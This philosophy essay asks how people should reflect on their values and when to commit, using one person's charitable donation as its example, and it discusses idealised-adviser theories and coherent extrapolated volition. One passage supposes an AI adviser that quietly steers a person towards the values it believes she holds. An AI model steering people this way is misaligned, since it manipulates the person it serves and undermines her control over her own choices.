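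Groups also do much better than individuals on logic puzzles, where one member can show the others the right answer. Nobody can do that for questions about future people, and Ambardekar acknowledges that people sometimes become more entrenched when others challenge their moral or political views. The reply defends some forms of discussion, particularly among people who disagree moderately, more than it defends anyone's claim to have thought for years. It does suggest asking anyone who makes that claim which people have criticised their view and what they changed as a result.

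### Tests, and how people can pass or fail them wrongly

Nora could start by asking her brother for the best objection to his view, in words that people who hold that objection would accept. If he says only that foreign charities waste money, he has probably not thought much about why a child in Malawi should count for less. If he says that the child's need is greater, that the money would do more good there, and that he can't fully explain why nearness outweighs this, he probably has thought about it. But he could have learned that answer from a book or an AI model the night before, and people who reflect well but can't debate would fail this test. A better test is to answer his objection in a way he is unlikely to have met before and see whether he can continue the argument.

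She can also ask what he used to believe, when he changed his mind and why. Years of work on a hard question usually change something, even if only how much weight a person gives one argument. But people can invent the causes of their changes, so old letters or dated notes are better evidence than memory. A dramatic conversion makes a good story whether or not any thinking produced it, and some people consider the alternatives carefully and rightly keep the view they started with.

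A third test is whether his verdicts stay the same when the order of the cases changes. She could give him several pairs of cases now and similar pairs in the opposite order in a few months. One changed verdict would mean little, because people often waver on close cases. Even many changes would not prove that he hadn't reflected, since the philosophers' verdicts also shifted with order. He could also pass easily by applying one crude rule to every case. The test is better at checking whether his opinions are as settled as he says than at measuring how much thought went into them.

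Finally, she can ask which questions he has not settled, what might settle them, and how the answers would change what he does. Sidgwick could have said exactly where his principles conflicted. Someone who has barely started reflecting often has no open questions, or says that the subject is complicated.

However, people can fake doubt as easily as confidence. Where humility is admired, someone can claim to be uncertain about future people without having considered any arguments, much as some of Perry's students used relativism as an excuse for not caring. In the invented count, 30 of the 100 people do not report clear values, and 16 of those 30 have not really reflected, so doubt would mislead her more than half the time, though it is still a better sign than confidence. A specific doubt is harder to fake. For example, her brother might say that he can't decide whether creating happy people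 is good, and that he would support the pandemic group if he became convinced that it is.

No single test is likely to be enough. Suppose that 20 of 100 people have reflected much, and that 80% of them would pass a given test, along with 25% of the other 80. Then 16 of the 36 people who passed, or 44%, would have reflected much. If a second test worked equally well and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 13 of the 20 and 5 of the 80 would pass both, and the share would rise to 72%. The real gain would be smaller, because articulate people have an advantage on most of these tests, so the errors would be related.

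Nora can use the same tests on herself, but she shouldn't be the only judge of the results. She could write out her argument and the best objection to it, and give both to someone who disagrees with her, without saying which side is hers. If that person can easily tell which is hers from the quality of the writing, she probably hasn't thought enough about the other side.

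## Deciding when to stop reflecting and commit

Suppose Nora has tested herself and believes she has thought seriously about her question, but she still has the $50,000 in her account. There will always be another book to read or objection to answer, so she has to decide whether she has reflected enough. Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes two strategies for reflecting, which differ mainly in when a person forms convictions. Gloor defines a conviction as an opinion that someone protects against unwanted change.

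People who reflect open-mindedly try to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and put off forming convictions. People who reflect conservatively protect some opinions from the start and judge other ideas by them. Most people do some of each. Nora, for example, might treat her wish to help others as settled but stay open about how much future people count. Gloor thinks either extreme is a bad idea for the vast majority of people.

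### Why one strategy may not end and the other ends easily

Reflection is supposed to produce an answer, so even an open-minded person has to start forming convictions at some point. If there is a correct moral view and she can recognise it, she should form her convictions when she sees it. Otherwise, she has no way to know when to start. She can ask whether future people count, then how far to trust her intuitions about that, then how much an intuition should weigh against a simple principle, but she can't answer any of these questions without assuming something she hasn't examined yet. In a 2025 exchange with Wei Dai in the comments on the blog post *Reminder*, Gloor argues that reasoning never ends unless the person fixes some basic assumptions about how to reason.

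The philosopher Harry Frankfurt faced a similar problem with desires, since people can ask whether they want to have a desire, and then whether they want to have that second desire. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), he compared ending this series of questions to checking a sum repeatedly and at some point decisively accepting an answer. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* questions whether ideas such as decisive commitment solve the problem. The comparison also leaves out Nora's difficulty. A sum has a correct total, so careful checks should agree, but her tenth month of thought might contradict her ninth, and she would not know which to trust.

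A conservative person has an easier time because she knows roughly where she will end up. If Nora decides never to give up the judgment that she owes the nurses something, she can rule out many moral views at once. She will feel surer, her values will settle more choices, and she will probably give the same answers next year. Separate runs of her reflection would also tend to agree, because each would start from that judgment. But if she had protected the judgment that only the number of lives saved matters, she might have become just as clear and given the hospice nothing. Some of her clarity would come from what she assumed, and she should not count that part as evidence that reflection has worked.

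### Three views of the mountains

In Gloor's picture of mountains in fog, whether Nora should keep reflecting or commit depends on how many mountains she can see and, if there are several, on whether one attracts her.

| What Nora sees | Her situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fog | She doesn't yet know the main options, or suspects she is framing the question badly | Keep reflecting |
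| One mountain | She understands the alternatives, and one answer is plainly better | Commit to it |
| Several mountains, one of which attracts her | She understands several defensible answers and already cares about one | Commit to it, knowing that others may reasonably choose differently |
| Several mountains, none of which attracts her | Any choice feels arbitrary | Look further if waiting is cheap; otherwise choose one or combine them |

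The last two rows describe the same landscape, but Nora has more to lose by reopening the question if she already has a mountain. If she has none, she could combine the answers with a moral parliament, in which each view gets a share of the votes. People usually propose this for uncertainty about which view is true. Gloor points out that here it would only be a way of coping with indecision, since there would be no further fact for Nora to be uncertain about.

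Nora can't check her understanding of the question against the truth. Views that seem separate to her might be parts of one larger view she hasn't yet recognized. Some uncertainty will always remain, so she can't wait for it to disappear before she commits. She can get some idea of how much she is missing by trying to defend a rival view so well that its supporters can't tell her from one of their own (an ideological Turing test). She can also list the considerations she has met in the past three months. If several of them changed how she understood the question, she should expect more. If she could have predicted nearly all of them, she has probably found most of what she can for now.

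### Whether values are discovered or made

Even if Nora knows her options, it is not obvious what she would be doing by committing to one. If values are discovered, there is already a fact about what she would conclude after long, open-minded reflection, and she would be guessing at it by committing now. If values are made, though, there may be no such fact until she adopts some principles and lives by them.

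Some experiences feel like discoveries. In *On attunement* (2024), Carlsmith gives the example of the writer Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's music for much of her life because it sounded like noise to her. Then, on a visit to Tintern Abbey, she found herself humming it, and it now moves her to tears. Carlsmith thinks moral experiences can be like this. People often learn no new facts but feel they have finally noticed something important. Carlsmith trusts such experiences more than many stronger feelings, such as hunger or pride, but leaves open what they are ultimately based on.

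In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith gives a case that fits the other view better. Someone eating pork is horrified to hear about a man who keeps his dog in a crate too small for it to roll over. She knows that farms treat pigs much the same way, but this doesn't bother her. When she looks for a pattern in her reactions, she finds that she sympathises with the animals her culture happens to protect.

Carlsmith thinks a person's feelings do not settle whether she cares about pigs while she is still deciding whether to eat them. If she stops eating pork because pigs suffer, then their suffering moved something in her, and it is fair to call that caring. Her choice is therefore part of what makes it true that she cares. This has limits, since nobody can just decide to love eating bricks. But someone who keeps asking what an ideal version of herself would value may never make the choice. Carlsmith objects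 on several grounds to treating that ideal self as an authority, and concludes, in a passage Gloor quotes, that people must actively create themselves, often in the here and now.

Moral realists may have to take a similar step. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that even if people know, as a matter of fact, what they ought to do, that does not settle what to do. Nora could know that future people count as much as living ones and still have to decide whether to act on it.

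Gloor takes a position between the view that we discover our values and the view that we create them, but adds that forming a conviction often doesn't feel like a choice. Some people find, once they understand the options, that they already have a strong view. Nora may discover that she can't abandon the hospice. If she has no strong view about creating happy people, she may have to form one or accept that her values don't settle the question.

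Carlsmith's account explains how a value becomes Nora's own, but not whether that value is good. Carlsmith also imagines a man who says he treats all men equally while he owns slaves. The man is wrong about himself, and he could correct the mistake by freeing the slaves, but also by no longer claiming to believe in equality.

### The argument from past mistakes

People who committed to their values a thousand years ago would have committed to much that seems appalling now. In the *Reminder* exchange, Wei Dai asks whether Gloor would have advised them to fix their basic assumptions about reasoning and, if not, why people today shouldn't wait another thousand years. People may one day be far more intelligent, or be able to find out what they would conclude after a century of thought from any given starting point. Wei Dai thinks it would be better to wait until then to choose assumptions.

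Gloor replies that a much more intelligent person might see many more considerations and still feel lost, and would have missed opportunities in the meantime. Gloor also doubts that people work as hard for values they are unsure of, and believes staying uncertain would have led to fewer useful ideas about reducing suffering.

In an earlier exchange with Wei Dai, Gloor suggested deciding some questions now and leaving others open. Future science might transform our understanding of consciousness, so it makes sense to wait before forming convictions about it. The choice between living mainly for oneself and living mainly for others depends less on new technology or complicated philosophy, and people have to make it anyway. Wei Dai also worried that someone could keep a conviction only by refusing to hear arguments against it. Gloor answered that a conviction is just a view that someone is very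 confident they will keep, and that it is fine if people are occasionally wrong about that.

Past mistakes are a strong argument against commitments that nobody can reopen, but a weaker one against commitment in general. A slaveholder who kept an open mind about slavery for forty years would probably have kept his slaves all that time. Abolitionists had to become convinced while many people around them still disagreed. Gloor mentions Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to abolish slavery, give women equal rights and stop punishing homosexual acts. But we pick out Bentham because we now agree with him, and other people of his time were just as sure of the opposite. Understanding the alternatives does not guarantee a good conviction either, since Aristotle knew that some people thought slavery was unjust and still defended it.

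When Nora commits, she can reduce this risk by writing down what would make her reconsider. For example, she might decide to favour people alive today but promise to revisit the question if she finds a convincing account of why creating happy people is good. Her commitment would then guide what she does without preventing her from learning.

### Whether another month is worth it

According to Gloor, further reflection is worthwhile if what people learn about their values is worth more than what they lose by acting later. Suppose Nora has narrowed her choice to two gifts. The one she would later endorse is worth 100 units and the other 40. She has a 60% chance of picking the right one today, and another month of thought would raise that to 70%.

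value of choosing today = (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 40) = 76

value of choosing in a month = (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 40) = 82

The month of reflection gains her 6, so she should wait if the delay loses less than that. If the nets would arrive too late for peak malaria season, the delay might lose 15, and she should give now.

A second month will probably gain her less. If it raised her chance only from 70% to 73%, it would be worth 1.8, so she should stop if a month's delay would lose her 2. She may need to look further ahead than one month, though, because some work helps only once it is finished. Half a course in ethics might leave her no better at choosing, even if the whole course would help a lot.

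The difference between the gifts matters as much as the improvement in her chances of choosing the better one. If the other gift were worth 90 instead of 40, the first month would gain her only 1. People often agonise over choices because the options are about equally good, and they could safely think less about those. But a choice can also feel close when one option is much better and the person can't tell which. Nora's choice between nets and preventing pandemics may be like this. If so, even a small improvement in her chances is worth a lot.

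### When different runs would endorse different gifts

The calculation assumes there is one gift Nora would later endorse. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) makes a similar assumption about people's plans for their lives and says in a footnote that he does so for simplicity.

Suppose instead that Nora would come to favour nets in half the runs of her reflection and the pandemic group in the other half. In each run, she would rate her favourite at 100 and the other gift at 40. If she gives to nets today, her gift is worth 70 on average. If she reflects for a month first and follows her conclusion, she will rate her gift at 100 either way, so the month of reflection seems to gain her 30.

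But she would get the same gain of 30 from a month with a very persuasive friend, or from anything else that left her sure of one option. The month changed the standard she judges by instead of helping her meet the one she already had. Judged by the average of all the runs, her later gift is worth 70 again. By that measure, she gained nothing by waiting, and any harm from the delay left her worse off.

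Thinking can still help Nora rule out options. Rawls argues that the principles of rational choice leave a group of plans that are all better than any plan outside the group, but no better or worse than each other. To choose among them, he relies on what the person would choose after careful deliberation. *Deliberative rationality* (2015), a reference entry on this part of Rawls's theory, describes it as a capacity for choosing among the options that remain when the principles can't narrow them further. For Nora, no run is likely to end with her wanting to spend all the money on a sports car. She has a good reason to continue while she is still ruling out options. She should choose once another month no longer rules any out, or once it shows her which remaining option she prefers.

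Nora can't repeat her month, so she can't be sure which calculation applies. It would help to write down each week which gift she favours. If she keeps switching to match what she read last, she should doubt that more reading will bring her closer to an answer. Steady movement towards one gift is more encouraging, although it could also mean she has been adjusting the arguments to fit an early leaning.

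### Choices she can and cannot undo

Rawls's principle of postponement says that when people don't know which of several things they will want later, they should, other things equal, plan so that they can still choose any of them. But other things are often not equal, because waiting can also close off options. The hospice may shut before Nora decides, and someone who spends her forties wondering whether to have a child may no longer be able to have one. Nora should therefore ask whether she can undo the effects of waiting as well as those of choosing.

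| | Waiting costs little | Waiting loses something for good |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo the choice | Try the best option now and set a date to review it | Act now and review it later |
| She can't undo the choice | Wait while she is still learning things that could change her mind | Set a deadline before the option disappears, and commit only as much as she has to |

She can often make an irreversible choice more reversible by splitting it up. She couldn't take back a gift of $50,000, but she might send the hospice $5,000 to get through the winter, give the malaria charity $1,000 a month for a year with the option to stop, and keep the other $33,000 until she reviews the decision. The charities might do more with the whole sum now, but she could still change her mind about two thirds of the money.

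A choice may also be harder to undo than it looks, because after a year of giving to the malaria charity and telling her friends about it, Nora will have rehearsed the case for it many times. She should list in advance the results or arguments that would make her stop, and give the list to someone who would remind her.

### Signs of stopping too early or too late

Nora has probably stopped too early if she can't explain why a thoughtful person would choose differently, or if her conviction comes from a single source. Gloor is an anti-realist, but he still thinks a 14-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one of her books can be making a philosophical mistake. His list of bad reasons for forming convictions early includes the belief that nobody can be wrong about their own values if morality isn't objective. Another is the belief that a rational person must have a complete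 set of values, which might lead Nora to invent an answer to fill a gap.

Gloor counts it as a good reason to commit when someone can't help having a conviction and understands the alternatives well. Gloor also accepts that people may want to protect an important view if they don't trust themselves to resist changes they would not endorse. This second reason needs more care, because a cult member could use it to avoid talking to outsiders. It is more convincing from someone who can already state the best arguments against their view.

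Nora may have waited too long if she hopes that choosing will eventually stop feeling arbitrary. Gloor warns that this feeling may last until people get into the habit of forming their own views, and that those who never practise may always think they are not ready. Nora may also have waited too long if she doubts mainly because other people have different intuitions, or if she keeps moving her deadline without having learned anything. But Gloor considers it reasonable to keep reflecting if someone has honestly tried to form an opinion and still doesn't know what to think, or suspects that they have misunderstood the options.

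A person who still can't tell whether to stop reflecting could act for a month as though she had decided and notice what bothers her. A specific argument that she can't answer is a reason to reopen the question. If she is only bothered that she could have chosen differently, more thought is unlikely to help, because that will be true whatever she chooses.

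## Designing a procedure that defers to idealised values

Nora can decide how to reflect and when to stop as she goes, but anyone who designs a procedure to reflect for her must decide these things in advance. Suppose she gives her $50,000 to an AI system and asks it to donate the money as she would want after ideal reflection. The system's designer must choose who does the reflecting, what that person knows, in what order they learn it, how their mind may change along the way, and who judges the result.

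How exact these choices must be depends on how the result is used. Idealising subjectivism defines what is valuable for Nora by the result, so if two equally good designs disagree, there is no answer about what is valuable for her. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition only needs the result to be a reasonably accurate guide to what people value. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 draw this distinction in an article comparing Yudkowsky's proposal with older theories in moral philosophy.

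Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he was mistaken about where the diamond was, is an easy case. In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky describes how an AI could correct such a mistake. The AI would build an accurate model of how the person makes decisions, replace the false beliefs in the model with the AI's own better ones, and run the model again. For Fred, the result would be box B.

This works only if the model can separate beliefs from values, and Carlsmith doubts that human minds are built that way. A robot that makes paperclips might have its goal written in one part of its code. Its designer could make it much better informed and check that the goal was still there, but could also just read the goal and skip the idealising. Nora has no separate part that holds her goals. Her beliefs, habits, loyalties and wishes are mixed together, and the procedure has to turn them into a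 consistent set of values.

### Who reflects

Many philosophers have held that what is good for Nora is whatever her adviser would want her to want, where the adviser is Nora herself with full information and perfect reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" theories. What the adviser would want for herself would be a poor guide, because she and Nora have different needs. If Nora plans to see a film, she should look up when it starts, but her adviser would have no wish to look it up because she would already know.

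Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. One reason is that Nora would have many advisers, because she cares about different things at different ages. Nora at 30 and Nora at 60 might still disagree after learning everything. The designer could use Nora at 45, but would have no good reason to prefer her. To combine the advice, the designer would need a way to compare how much something matters to one adviser with how much it matters to another.

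Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament. The AI would simulate versions of Nora that start at different ages and develop along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. This would combine their views, but the outcome would depend on which versions are chosen. If most paths drove Nora mad, a random selection would give mad versions of her a majority. Accurate simulations of Nora might also be people in their own right, to whom the designer would have moral obligations. Gloor adds in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that they might not always cooperate.

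The designer also has to decide whether Nora has company. Gloor points out that years alone could make her lonely and bored, which might affect her conclusions. With other people around, she may say what impresses them or come to share the values of those she loves. If her brother lived with her in the house by the lake, she would probably be more likely to favour the hospice.

### What the reflecting person knows

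Full information is hard to give to anyone who is still recognisably Nora, even though it sounds like the least controversial condition. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. A decade as a nurse in Malawi might change Nora so much that she could no longer approach life in a convent with an open mind. Her adviser would therefore have to live each life without remembering the others, then regain all the memories at the end. But remembering a religious life with a sceptic's mind differs greatly from living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. A parliament avoids the memory problem because each member lives only one life, but then no member can compare all the lives.

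Rosati objects that a fully informed adviser may care about things that the actual person doesn't. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, describes someone who freely tells her friends about their faults. To know what this is like for them, her adviser has to feel their discomfort, and would probably want her to stop. But if the woman herself lacks that empathy, she may see no reason to listen, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate lover would. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so might have no character left on which to base a preference between them.

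Norlin replies that these arguments count only against *full* information. The designer could instead ask what Nora would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. This seems the best option for Nora, who can compare three charities without having lived every possible life. The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* gives a different reply, that people's ideals about what kind of person to be already help motivate them. A blunt woman who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason to listen to her kinder adviser, though one who is happy as she is might not.

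Sobel also remarks, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits full information removes play a large part in how people come to value things at all. This is harder to answer. Nora is grateful to the nurses partly because they had little time and gave so much of it to her father. A being with the memories of every possible life might understand this perfectly and still feel no gratitude.

Even true information can change people in ways they would not welcome. Carlsmith imagines a novel without lies or obvious errors of logic that turns its readers into egoists. Nora would expect the novel to brainwash her, but after reading it she would think it had enlightened her. If the designer leaves the novel out, she isn't fully informed, but if the designer includes it, she may decide to keep the $50,000. Gloor similarly imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other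 values for more of it. They might feel they had been convinced of a new morality, while everyone else could see that something had gone wrong.

### In what order they learn it

People may become more attached to a principle each time it helps them make their views fit together. If so, as Gloor points out, the principles Nora meets early have an advantage over those she meets late. Better memory or higher intelligence would not necessarily remove this advantage, because what she learns first affects how she understands the rest.

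Ten considerations can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Nobody knows what would make one order the right one, but the designer can run the reflection in a random sample of orders. If 95% of the runs end with Nora choosing bed nets, the order hardly matters. If the runs split evenly between nets and the pandemic group, her values are under-defined on this question, and the designer still has to choose where to send the money.

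Someone also has to put the considerations into words. Gloor doubts that an AI adviser can be completely neutral, since it can't do philosophy without some method of its own. An adviser that believed it knew Nora's values better than she did might steer her towards what it thought they were, without meaning to mislead her. Every run would then be biased in the same direction, so changing the order of the considerations would not reveal the problem.

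### How their mind may change

No ordinary brain can hold everything relevant, so a designer who insists on full information has to enlarge Nora's mind. Carlsmith imagines meeting an enhanced Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light moving between tiny machines. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and it can explain their appeal only by comparing them to happiness and abstract jazz. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, whose appeal the ordinary Carlsmith can easily see. The enhanced version may have understood something precious or gone badly wrong, and the ordinary one can't tell which. Nora would face the same problem if her AI system spent the $50,000 on something she saw no value in.

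Sobel fears that an idealised self might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Someone who has lost much of their mental ability in an accident may find it hard to judge their new life except by comparison with the old one. An idealised Nora might likewise judge the actual Nora's life, even a good one, by how far it falls short of her own. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that a parliament doesn't clearly solve this, and its members could all share the same bias.

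Less dramatic changes may matter as much. In Gloor's imagined house by the lake, the outside world is on pause, and nobody needs Nora's help. Many people commit to a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. Without that desperation, saving lives might start to feel to Nora like just another personal project, such as the novel she always meant to write. Gloor also cites Wei Dai's observation that people normally argue while competing for status and resources. Without that competition, they might think more honestly, or they might adopt values that could never motivate them in ordinary life.

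Other pitfalls on Gloor's list are easier to recognise as failures. Nora might ask for a simulation to learn about pleasure and stay in it for centuries. She might find the endless options so disorienting that she commits to anything just to get out. Outsiders might simulate her reflection to find ways of influencing it. Gloor thinks people can avoid such failures in theory but may struggle to in practice. It is also difficult for a designer to prevent them without taking sides. A designer who pulls Nora out of the pleasure simulation after a week has assumed that pleasure is not what she values most.

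### Who judges the result

The designer could judge the result by a standard that does not depend on Nora, such as whether she was consistent and well informed. But many results would meet that standard, and no fact settles how much weight she should give to simple principles compared with her intuitions. Carlsmith considers using the weighting that works in science, where simple theories have often turned out to be true. But on this view there is no independent truth about values for a simple theory to match, so it is unclear why the same weighting should apply.

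Nora's present opinions about how to reflect are not clearly a better standard, because she may be as torn about that as she is about the charities. Using them as the standard would also mean that they could never be mistaken. Suppose she approves of a procedure that puts consistency first, then learns that it would lead her to deny owing the nurses anything. She could reasonably conclude that the procedure is wrong and that she does owe them something.

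An idealised Nora can't settle the matter either, because the designer would first have to decide how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote using the best one. The resulting Nora's approval of the procedure isn't enough either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. The designer could add more checks, such as having ten copies of Nora think about each step for a thousand years before approving it, but someone could then ask why not a hundred copies or a million years.

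The researcher Matthew Barnett concludes that reflection on values has no canonical form. Barnett accepts narrow kinds of reflection, such as correcting factual mistakes or comparing two outcomes in detail, but objects to vague ones, such as reflecting on whether we really value happiness. People sometimes say they would accept any procedure that didn't deceive them and served no ulterior motive. Barnett replies that these conditions don't single out any natural kind of procedure, so the designer will have to make an arbitrary choice at some point.

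Barnett seems right about this, but some results would still be much less arbitrary than others. Carlsmith expects that few of a person's plausible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagreed about everything else, so a person could safely rely on them to rule that out. Carlsmith also thinks that people remain free to reject their idealised selves, even if every procedure produced the same one. Nora would not have to obey an idealised self that turned out to be a monster, though she would have learned something alarming about herself.

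### Whether separate reflections would end in the same place

Coherent extrapolated volition and the long reflection also need different people to end up with similar values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, argues that this is unlikely even if everyone has superintelligent advisers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the apparent agreement on many values today is weak evidence about the future. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate values all want them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences will both pay for hospitals. With far more powerful technology, the first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a waste. People also adjust their views to fit in. The Mormon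 Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People may also agree because they have hardly started to reflect. If two people leave the same spot and each walk 10 metres, they will still be close together whichever way they went. If they each walk 100 miles, a difference of only ten degrees in direction will leave them about 17 miles apart.

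Reflection is probably less direct than this, so we can also model it as a random walk. Suppose Nora and her brother start with the same view, represented by a point on a line. Each new argument moves each of them one unit to the left or right at random, independently of the other. The squared distance between them grows by 2 on average with each pair of steps, so their typical separation is:

separation after n steps each = √(2n)

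After 100 steps each, the typical distance is √200, or about 14. "Typical" here means the root mean square, the square root of the average squared distance.

Now suppose that something also pulls them towards a shared point, such as a correct moral view. Before each random step, each of them moves a tenth of the way to that point. In each round, this pull reduces their squared separation to 81% of its previous value (0.9 × 0.9), and the random steps then add 2. The separation stops growing when the loss equals the gain, at √(2 ÷ 0.19), or about 3.2.

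| Steps each | Typical separation without a pull | Typical separation with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3.2 |

In the model, a little reflection makes people disagree more whether or not anything pulls them together. The two columns are still fairly close after ten steps, so a disagreement that grows during a month of reading could occur with or without a pull. To detect a pull, researchers would need to follow people for much longer and see whether their differences stopped growing.

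A more telling test would use people who start far apart. If Nora and her brother began 20 units apart, 100 steps with the pull would bring them to within about 3 units of each other, while 100 steps without it would leave them about 24 apart. Researchers could recruit people from very different traditions, let them reflect without contact or a common adviser, and see whether they ended up closer together. They could also push people off course, for example with a persuasive one-sided essay, and see whether those people later returned.

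They would need to repeat the test with the same people as well as with different ones. Nora might always return to one point, and her brother to another 20 units away. Each would then reach much the same values in every run, but the two would never agree.

Even a shared pull need not come from moral truth, as Freivogel's simulations showed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest asking whether aliens and AI systems would converge on the same views too. If so, the cause is more likely to be something all of them can detect, such as much stronger arguments for one view, or a quality of good experiences that reveals their goodness. Nobody has run any of these tests properly. The surveys of philosophers come closest, and they show no sign of a pull towards one moral theory.

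Even a strong pull might leave people too far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians and want only to create as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions free parameters. People who aren't utilitarians have more of them, such as how to weigh welfare against beauty or knowledge. The method of reflection adds others, such as how far someone will let it take them from their original views. If two people had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, independently of the others, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time.

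How much this disagreement matters depends on how many futures are nearly as good as the best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe there are few, so a universe full of one person's favourite kind of happiness could be almost worthless to another. Someone who thinks many kinds of happy world would be about equally good can accept much more disagreement.

People may also decline to follow the values they would reach. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, someone buys their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of strangers. Their reflective self could try to explain why, but an argument that takes millions of years to appreciate may not persuade them quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

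### Whether humans mainly need more time

The long reflection would avoid some of these problems, because living people would do the thinking and could stop if they disliked where it was going. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objects that the name suggests people mainly lack time to think. Dai believes people are too flawed for time alone to be enough, and that neither smarter humans nor help from AI would easily fix the worst flaws.

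Dai lists eight human shortcomings. People have no workable moral theory, and they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. They overestimate their ability at both, and don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it. They use morality to compete for status, often in ways that discourage careful thought. They can have much of what they want, such as power, only if others don't. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. And because they underestimate all these problems, they trust partial solutions too much. If such people reflected for thousands of years, they could end up confidently agreeing on something terrible.

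As evidence of overconfidence, Dai cites FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of the institute where Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition. In both cases, Dai says, people tried to have the greatest possible impact while taking their own judgment for granted. Neither case proves much about humanity as a whole, and one commenter argues that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than bad philosophy. But the experiments with philosophers support Dai's general point, because many who said their opinions were settled were probably wrong about that.

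Dai still has some hope, because people have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, though Dai finds it mysterious how. If people can preserve the conditions that made this progress possible, and give nobody the power to derail it, it may continue until they can be trusted to reshape the universe.

Toby Ord, one of the main proponents of the long reflection, commented that *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes almost exactly how he sees it. In his view, philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality dramatically over the past three thousand years, though messily and often with only a few scattered people free to think about it. He believes this process should succeed if people remove the traps where it could get stuck and give it enough time. Ideally it would have thousands of years, and he has calculated that it could continue for up to millions of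 years before people lost a significant share of the future. He is also wary of giving the process a formal structure, because that could make it more likely to get stuck.

Ord and Dai still disagree about what should come first. Ord wants humanity to secure itself against catastrophe and then reflect, and expects any remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai doubts that people can be secure before they have largely corrected themselves. Until then, they might take an irreversible wrong turn, or stop reflecting too early because they are sure they have finished. Ord concedes that Dai could be right about the traps, but isn't sure what it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy.

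Three thousand years of progress is encouraging, but it is a single run of history, and people judge it by values that the same history produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that values would seem to have improved wherever they had ended up. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now admire more authoritarian values and see history as steady progress towards them. This objection is weaker for changes such as the abolition of slavery, which people can defend with arguments that don't depend on who won.

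However, the causes of past progress may not work for future problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much of it came from oppressed groups that protested and organised for themselves, which chickens and people who do not exist yet can't do. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. A commenter on Dai's post adds that technology has made decent behaviour easier, since rich people no longer need slaves to live comfortably. If much of the progress in Ord's three thousand years came from causes like these, more time will help only where the same causes still operate.

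### Remedies and their limits

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. People would begin with obvious improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction and the most destructive kinds of conflict, and then decide from that better position what to improve next. Nora would only have to trust a slightly calmer and better informed Nora, not a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Christiano accepts that this soon becomes less useful, because after the obvious improvements people face hard questions about which changes are improvements. Even the early steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

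Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody approved as a whole. If each version of Nora kept 99% of the previous version's values, only about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 steps. The designer could ask the original Nora to approve every tenth version, but she might reject real insights because she couldn't follow them.

Approval is also weak evidence if the person can't tell information from manipulation. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. A stranger reveals a large factor, which is easy to check, and then hypnotises the person into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. The person accepts both as useful information. Someone pointed out in reply that a number has definite factors however anyone searches for them, but values may not have definite answers in the same way. If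 they don't, the problem is worse, because Nora would have nothing to check the hypnotist's answer against.

The designer could instead run the reflection many times and act only where the runs agree. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this rule to the idealised values of different people. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone's idealised self might object to being turned into paperclips, but these selves might never agree on pizza toppings. Suppose 52 of 100 runs end with Nora choosing nets, 48 end with the pandemic group, and none ends with the hospice. The AI system could rule out the hospice with some confidence, but the runs are split too evenly for it to choose between the other two.

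This protects Nora from accidents in a single run, but not from a flaw that all the runs share, such as a biased adviser. The designer also has to choose how much agreement is enough, and what the procedure should do when the runs agree less than that.

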